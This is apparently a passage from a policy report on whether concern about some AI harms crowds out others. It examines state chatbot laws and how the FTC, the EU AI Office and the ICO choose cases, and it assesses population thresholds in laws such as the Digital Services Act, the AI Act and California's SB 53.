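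The polls made people choose the most important problem facing the country, whereas Hoes and Gilardi let people rate each danger separately. The two findings are compatible because someone can become more worried about extinction, stay just as worried about bias, and still change which one they would name first.

Later work suggests that competition is common but not universal. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed the same kind of poll from 1958 to 2020 and found that American public concern was essentially competitive throughout. Issues of material security were more likely to compete, while issues of non-material values were more likely to rise together. If the same holds within AI, electricity bills and job losses should compete more than privacy and discrimination do. Closely related issues can also compete. After the Sewol ferry sank off South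 Korea in 2014, media attention to the ship's owner displaced attention to the government's part in the disaster.

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe are counting on attention to other AI issues to help their cause. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least. It also notes that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. The paper proposes using such concerns to build demand for wider rules. The message tests support the idea that these concerns can mobilise people, but they can't show that a parent who campaigns about chatbots will go on to support a law about bioweapons.

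### The state sessions of 2025 and 2026

State laws are better evidence of displacement than polls because they show how legislatures used their time. At first sight, the counts fit displacement. States passed 13 more chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but 12 fewer AI laws overall, so laws on all other AI subjects fell by 25. At least 11 of those 25 are missing because Texas held no session in 2026. The remaining fall is at most 14, close to the rise in chatbot laws. Broad discrimination bills also stalled in the same months, and Colorado weakened its broad law.

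The close match is partly coincidence. Brennen's chatbot count for 2026 includes some laws that only resemble companion chatbot laws, and states passed several of those in 2025 too, so the true rise is smaller. Data-centre laws contribute almost nothing, since Brennen counts them separately and their number barely changed. States also have no fixed quota of AI laws. AI accounts for well under 1% of what state legislatures pass, so an extra hour spent on chatbots could just as easily have been taken from a bill about roads.

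The timing fits displacement less well. Broad discrimination bills had also failed in 2025, when chatbot bills were still rare, so something else was already stopping them. Miller (2025), reporting for the news service MLex that October, described legislators moving from sweeping bills on high-risk systems to narrower ones, with companion chatbots a prime target. The legislators faced resistance from the technology industry and the Trump administration, and threats of a federal moratorium. On this account, they turned to chatbots after the broad bills had already stalled.

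Two other comparisons suggest that chatbot bills did not displace broad discrimination bills. First, laws limiting health insurers' use of AI increased alongside chatbot laws. Like the failed discrimination bills, they deal with automated decisions, but in only one industry. If chatbots had taken the time available for automated decisions, these laws should have suffered too. Second, legislators introduced chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, while around nine other states held sessions but had no chatbot bills. Broad discrimination bills did not do well in those states either, though some of them may not have had one.

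State laws passed in 2025 don't suggest that work on companion chatbots crowds out work on frontier models. The only two states that passed companion chatbot laws that year, California and New York, were also the only two that passed laws on frontier models. Both have large, well-staffed legislatures, so this doesn't show that a part-time legislature could do both. Some states have avoided the choice by putting both subjects into one bill. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* found such bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah in 2026. A combined bill needs only one place on the legislative calendar, but it can draw opposition from people who object to either half.

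One issue could still displace another within a particular committee. A chairman who spent an afternoon on chatbots may well have left a bill on AI in hiring unheard, and a count of laws would not show that.

### Public concern, committee time and agency staff

Competition for public concern is the easiest kind to measure. Pollsters could ask the same people every month to divide 100 points among AI problems, then compare their answers before and after an event such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, when his warning about extinction received heavy news coverage. The critics would be right about the public if points moved to extinction from bias or chatbots, but wrong if the points came from people who had previously cared most about AI's benefits to business or about nothing in particular. Following the same people matters because a stable average can hide individual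 shifts in opposite directions.

To study committee time, researchers need calendars rather than opinions, so that they can check which planned hearings each committee dropped when a new subject arrived. Congress offers a possible test. In April 2026, Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported that lawmakers were increasingly focused on chatbots' risks to children. By September, after serious cyber incidents, many were more concerned about companies losing control of frontier models, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). If hearings on children fell in the committees that took up loss of control but held steady in the others, displacement would be the most likely cause. If they fell in every committee, the cause would more probably be that members were campaigning. Witness lists would also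 help. Lewallen points out in Policy & Politics that putting an issue on the agenda also gives priority to its advocates, so a turn towards loss of control could mean that parents are no longer called to testify, even if the number of AI hearings stays the same.

AI issues probably compete most fiercely for agency staff, because a small technical team can't grow in a month. Critics have also made their most specific complaint about this competition. In 2024 civil-society groups wrote to the US commerce secretary about the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops ways to test technology, and its new AI Safety Institute. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) explains that the groups did not want emerging concerns to overshadow well-known harms that needed continued investment. Staff hours and budgets for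 each project, before and after the institute opened, would show whether that happened. Researchers would have to separate people the agency moved from people it hired with new money, since only the moves took staff away from other work.

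## How agencies choose cases and how laws count people

A legislature can ignore a problem for years without breaking any rule, but an agency has less freedom because legislatures give it duties, judges set deadlines for it, the public sends it complaints and politicians announce its priorities. Some of the laws it enforces also use the number of users, victims or deaths to determine which companies have extra duties. Agencies therefore have more reason than legislatures to follow the number of people affected, but it is hard to tell whether they do.

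### What fills an agency's time

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has duties under more than 80 laws, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. It handles competition as well as consumer protection, and 600 of the 1,183 posts in its budget request are for competition. Much of the competition work can't wait. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait for a fixed period, usually 30 days, while the FTC decides whether to look more closely. A complaint about a chatbot has no such deadline, so it is easier to postpone. Once the FTC has sued a company, the agency's lawyers must also follow the judge's timetable. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that expensive lawsuits were one reason the agency needed more money.

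New laws add to agencies' work. Under the Take It Down Act, the FTC is building a website where people can report platforms that fail to remove intimate images published without consent, and it plans to open investigations as reports arrive. Congress chose this subject, so part of the FTC's caseload will reflect Congress's priorities rather than the agency's judgement of what harms the most people.

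The president also influences what the FTC works on. The FTC's budget request lists President Trump's priorities, which include protecting children online and fighting what the agency calls censorship by big technology companies. Political direction can also end AI cases. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

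Other cases arrive as referrals. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities, which can ask it to examine a system the office supervises. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the office four months to tell them whether it will act, or why it won't. The deadline is only for a reply, so a short-staffed office can still turn cases down. The office can also act on a complaint or on its own initiative.

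Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has to investigate every complaint "to the extent appropriate". The ICO's *Data protection framework* lists what staff consider when deciding how far to investigate. They ask whether the harm is severe, whether it affects children or others who need extra support, and whether it has a significant impact on "a substantial number of people". They also ask whether people had any choice about handing over their data and whether the subject is one of the ICO's published priorities. Staff may simply record a complaint that doesn't meet these criteria.

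The ICO has not said how many people it considers substantial. When some respondents to its consultation on the framework asked for worked examples, it answered that the criteria should not be too narrow, according to the ICO's *The proposed framework document criteria and how we'll assess harm*. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, in *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO's approach*, called the thresholds vague and arbitrary and feared that the ICO could ignore harm to many people if the subject wasn't one of its priorities. That fear is reasonable, but the ICO has to drop some complaints. It received 22,680 in the first three months of 2026, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to the ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026). It aims to answer 80% within 90 days but managed 23%.

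### Staff, money and AI cases

| | FTC | EU AI Office | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,100 funded for 2026 | 140 to 165, about 35 of them on enforcement | Roughly 1,000 |
| Yearly budget | $383.6 million | Within the Commission's budget | £106.4 million spent in 2025/26 |
| Reports from the public | 9.2 million added to its database in 2025 | Complaint tool new in August 2026 | 22,680 in three months |
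| Main AI work, 2025–26 | Lawsuits over false claims about AI; inquiry into chatbots and children | Information requests to over 30 companies | Questions to model developers; guidance on automated decisions; Grok investigation |

The FTC's budget for 2026 is 10% lower than for 2025. The National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026) gives the staffing level that Congress approved with the 2026 budget. The ICO's spending figures come from its *March 2026 management accounts*. All the FTC and ICO figures cover much more than AI.

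Figures for the AI Office's staff vary. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, while the news site Forkast puts the total at about 165 after an expansion. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, said 35 work on enforcement and argued that so few people should concentrate on the companies with the most capable models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

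The FTC highlights two AI cases from its 2025 fiscal year, both involving false advertising. Workado said its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53%. Ascend Ecom allegedly promised that its AI tools would earn customers thousands of dollars a month from online shops. The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots is closer to the subjects that state legislators took up. The inquiry is a study, but it could lead to a prosecution.

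The AI Office gained its main enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. The Commission's first reported use of them was to request information about security, safety and copyright, as described in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Ukrainian news report. The Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, so the recipients weren't necessarily the companies that worried it most.

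The ICO has made AI and biometrics one of its three priorities, alongside children's privacy and online tracking. In early 2026 it was questioning the developers of large AI models about their written answers to an earlier request. In February it opened an investigation of X and xAI over sexualised images that users made with Grok. The European Commission had opened its own investigation of X over Grok in January, under the law on online platforms rather than the AI Act.

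### Who complains

In its 2025 fiscal year, the FTC filed 49 new consumer protection cases in federal court or before its own judges. The database it shares with other enforcement agencies gained an average of nearly 190,000 reports per case filed. FTC staff use these reports to help decide what to investigate, so it matters whether the people who file reports resemble the people who were harmed.

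In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018) compared the two groups in nine fraud cases where the FTC had lists of victims. The table shows four of them. Total losses are the number of victims multiplied by the average loss.

| Type of fraud | Victims | Average loss | Total loss | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disclosed | 12.3 million | $40 to $90 | $490 million to $1.1 billion | 4,271 | 0.35 |
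| Dietary supplements | 681,124 | $90 | $61 million | 650 | 0.95 |
| Money transfers in imposter scams | 2,641 | $500 | $1.3 million | 289 | 109 |
| Business opportunity | 1,801 | $2,800 | $5 million | 259 | 144 |

The largest fraud had nearly 7,000 times as many victims as the business opportunity scheme but only 16 times as many complaints. Its victims together lost at least 98 times as much money, so the number of complaints understates its size in both people and dollars. This pattern contradicts the idea that complaints lead agencies to the harms that affect the most people, though it might not bother someone who thinks a few grave losses matter more than many small ones.

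Victims also complained less often in some places than in others. Raval estimated that complaints per victim would be 61% lower in an area where everyone was black than in one where nobody was, and 43% lower in an area where everyone was Hispanic than in one where nobody was. The gap also appeared in frauds that cost people thousands of dollars, whose victims must usually have known that something had gone wrong. Raval therefore thought that lower social trust was a likelier cause than lack of information.

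An agency can partly correct for this by giving extra weight to complaints from areas that complain too little. Raval calculated that complaints from mostly black areas should count about double. Weighting doesn't help with a harm that nobody reports, because there are no complaints to weight. The study also covered only companies with at least 150 complaints, which excluded frauds that hardly anyone noticed.

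Choosing cases from complaints favours people who know they were harmed, and this bias is probably worse for AI than for fraud. Surveys of fraud victims are less selective than complaints. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of cases, though all of those surveyed knew enough about the fraud to describe it. Rejected job applicants rarely learn that software was involved, but parents who find their child's conversations with a chatbot have something to show an investigator.

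The ICO's plan to count complaints about each organisation has the same weakness. If complaints pass a set number within a certain period, the ICO may look for a wider problem. This could reveal a company that mistreats thousands of people who know about it, but an employer with faulty screening software might never draw enough complaints. Audits can find such cases. In 2024 the ICO examined several companies' AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, which few applicants could have discovered for themselves.

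### What each law counts

Laws that use numbers of people differ widely in what they count. Some set a fixed threshold, while others have officials consider the number along with other facts.

| Law | What it counts | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Extra duties for the platform |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Businesses registered to use a model | 10,000 | Officials presume a high impact on the EU market |
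| EU AI Act, Article 7 | Extent of use and of possible harm | None | May help put a use of AI on the high-risk list |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 | Deaths | 1 | The event is a "serious incident" |
| GDPR, Article 83 | People affected by a violation | None | Influences the fine |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths and serious injuries in one incident, or property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | The largest developers must plan for the risk |

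The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets its threshold for very large platforms at about a tenth of the EU's population. Platforms above it must assess their risks to the public every year, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. The threshold now also affects who supervises AI systems. The AI Office supervises those built into very large platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), while national authorities supervise most others. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes exceptions, such as AI used in law enforcement.

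Even when a law sets a fixed number, people can disagree about whom to count. The clothing retailer Zalando argued that only customers who saw other sellers' products on its site should count, which would have given it about 30 million users. In September 2025 an EU court accepted the European Commission's figure of more than 83 million, because Zalando could not show which customers had seen only its own products.

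Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, contains the two AI Act lists, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. Annex XIII has seven criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk*, a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. Two are about users, and the other five are mostly about the model's size, data and abilities. The 10,000 figure counts businesses, each of which might serve ten customers or ten million, so it is a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. The act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a figure that a company can work out before anyone uses the model.

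Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists eleven criteria but sets no numerical thresholds. The Commission must consider how widely people use the AI system, how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group. It must also consider whether people can opt out, how vulnerable they are, whether the outcome is reversible, what good the system does, and whether existing law already deals with the problem. The list includes most of the factors favored by people who would set priorities by expected harm, and most of those favored by their critics, but it doesn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other.

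Article 7 also applies only within the eight areas that the act already lists, such as employment, education and policing. Because companion chatbots aren't on that list, the Commission couldn't use Article 7 to classify them as high-risk even if they harmed millions of people. EU lawmakers would have to change the act first.

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, requires regulators setting a fine to consider how many people a violation affected and how much damage they suffered. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. But the rule applies only after a regulator has chosen a case, and the maximum fine depends on the company's revenue. In early 2026 the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, fined Reddit £14.47 million and the owner of the image site Imgur £247,590 for mishandling children's data. Reddit has far more users and far more revenue, so the 58-fold difference doesn't show how much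 the number of children affected the fines.

American consumer law has no list of this kind, but it does let regulators consider how many people are harmed. The FTC can act against an unfair practice only if it causes, or is likely to cause, "substantial injury". Since 1980, the agency's policy has been that a small harm to many people can qualify.

California's threshold of 50 covers only certain kinds of disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations wouldn't meet the definition, because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident. California does require developers to report a loss of control over a model that kills or injures even one person. New York's legislature chose a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, with the same $1 billion alternative, but the governor then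 negotiated amendments modelled on California's law.

### Just below and just above the line

Suppose two social networks have built-in companion chatbots that seriously harm one user in 100,000 each year, while a small companion app seriously harms one in 500.

| Invented service | Monthly users in the EU | People seriously harmed in a year | Extra duties under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
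| Network A | 44.9 million | 449 | No |
| Network B | 45.1 million | 451 | Yes |
| Companion app | 400,000 | 800 | No |

Network B harms two more people than network A, but it has to pay for audits and yearly risk assessments, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. The AI Office would supervise network B's chatbot. A national authority would supervise network A's chatbot, unless the company had also made the underlying AI model, in which case the AI Office would supervise it. The companion app has less than 1% as many users as either network but harms nearly twice as many people, and it has none of these extra duties.

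The Digital Services Act makes its cutoff of 45 million users slightly less abrupt. Platforms average their user numbers over six months, and a very large platform keeps its status until it has stayed below the cutoff for a whole year. These rules stop companies from moving in and out of the category every few weeks, but they don't help with the companion app.

California's threshold is less sharp in practice than on paper, where an attack that killed 51 people would meet it and one that killed 50 would not. Developers use the definition to plan for future disasters, and nobody can predict a death toll that precisely.

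### What thresholds miss and what they save

Regulators have already had to deal with dangerous small services. In May 2025 the Commission opened investigations into four pornographic sites over the protection of children. The same day, it announced that one of them, Stripchat, would lose its status as a very large platform because it no longer had enough users. Having fewer users does not make such a site safer for a child who visits it. National regulators began a joint effort on smaller pornographic sites at the same time. This partly filled the gap in oversight, but they have to find those sites without the risk reports that very large platforms must produce.

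The main argument for thresholds is that they save work. Suppose an agency had to decide which of 1,000 AI services to supervise closely, and applying a list like Article 7's took one person two weeks per service. At 46 working weeks a year, the job would take 43 people a year, more than the AI Office's enforcement staff. If the agency instead used a threshold, and checking each service's published user count took an hour, one person could finish in about six months. Companies can also predict the result of a threshold, so they have less to dispute.

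A legislature can keep most of this saving and still cover grave harm on small services by setting a threshold for routine duties, such as yearly audits, and no minimum for the worst conduct. In 2026, for example, the EU banned AI systems made to produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent, however few users a system has. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. This approach saves less staff time than a threshold alone because someone still has to find the small offenders.

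### Whether agencies follow numbers more closely than legislatures

Agencies have more written rules than legislatures do about considering how many people a problem affects. The ICO's staff have to ask whether a problem affects many people, while state legislators don't have to ask this before introducing a bill. A summary in MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026) indicates that the ICO kept large groups among its priorities when it updated the framework in July.

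The cases themselves are much weaker evidence that agencies choose cases by the number of people affected. The FTC's largest consumer case of 2025 fits that idea, since Amazon allegedly enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent, but the case was not about AI. In its AI work, the agency has mostly pursued false advertising and questioned chatbot companies. Neither of the AI cases it highlighted for 2025 concerned software that decides who gets a job or a home, although such software affects far more people than Workado's detector did. The law partly explains this, since other regulators handle much of insurance and employment.

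News seems to influence agencies at least as much as it does legislatures. The FTC sent its orders to chatbot companies 16 days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The Commission opened its Grok investigation about a month after the flood of images began, but Grok had produced millions of images by then, so it is hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of scale. Agencies can move this fast because a few officials can approve an inquiry, whereas a law needs a majority in a legislature.

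The AI Office has relied less on individual complaints so far. Before the office's powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that it would probably begin with priorities common to all the large model providers, such as safety and security. Together, those companies have hundreds of millions of users. But the office would probably have chosen most of the same companies if it cared only about dangerous capabilities, since the most capable models are often the most widely used.

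The evidence so far doesn't show that agencies follow the number of people affected more closely than legislatures do. A fair test would need records of both the cases an agency opened and those it turned down, including each case's subject, how the agency heard about it, roughly how many people it affected and how badly, and how many hours staff spent on it. If an agency received 200 equally serious reports and opened 20 of the 100 affecting the most people but only five of the rest, that would be good evidence that the number of people affected influenced its choices. Researchers could then rank AI issues by staff hours, using the same kind of ranking as for state laws.

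Independent audits would have to supply the estimates that complaints can't. Researchers would also have to separate cases that an agency chose from those that a law or a court required, or they might credit the FTC with a decision about deepfakes that Congress had made. Most of the other information should be easy to collect. The ICO introduced new tools for tracking investigations in early 2026, and its staff could use them to record how each case began and roughly how many people it affected.
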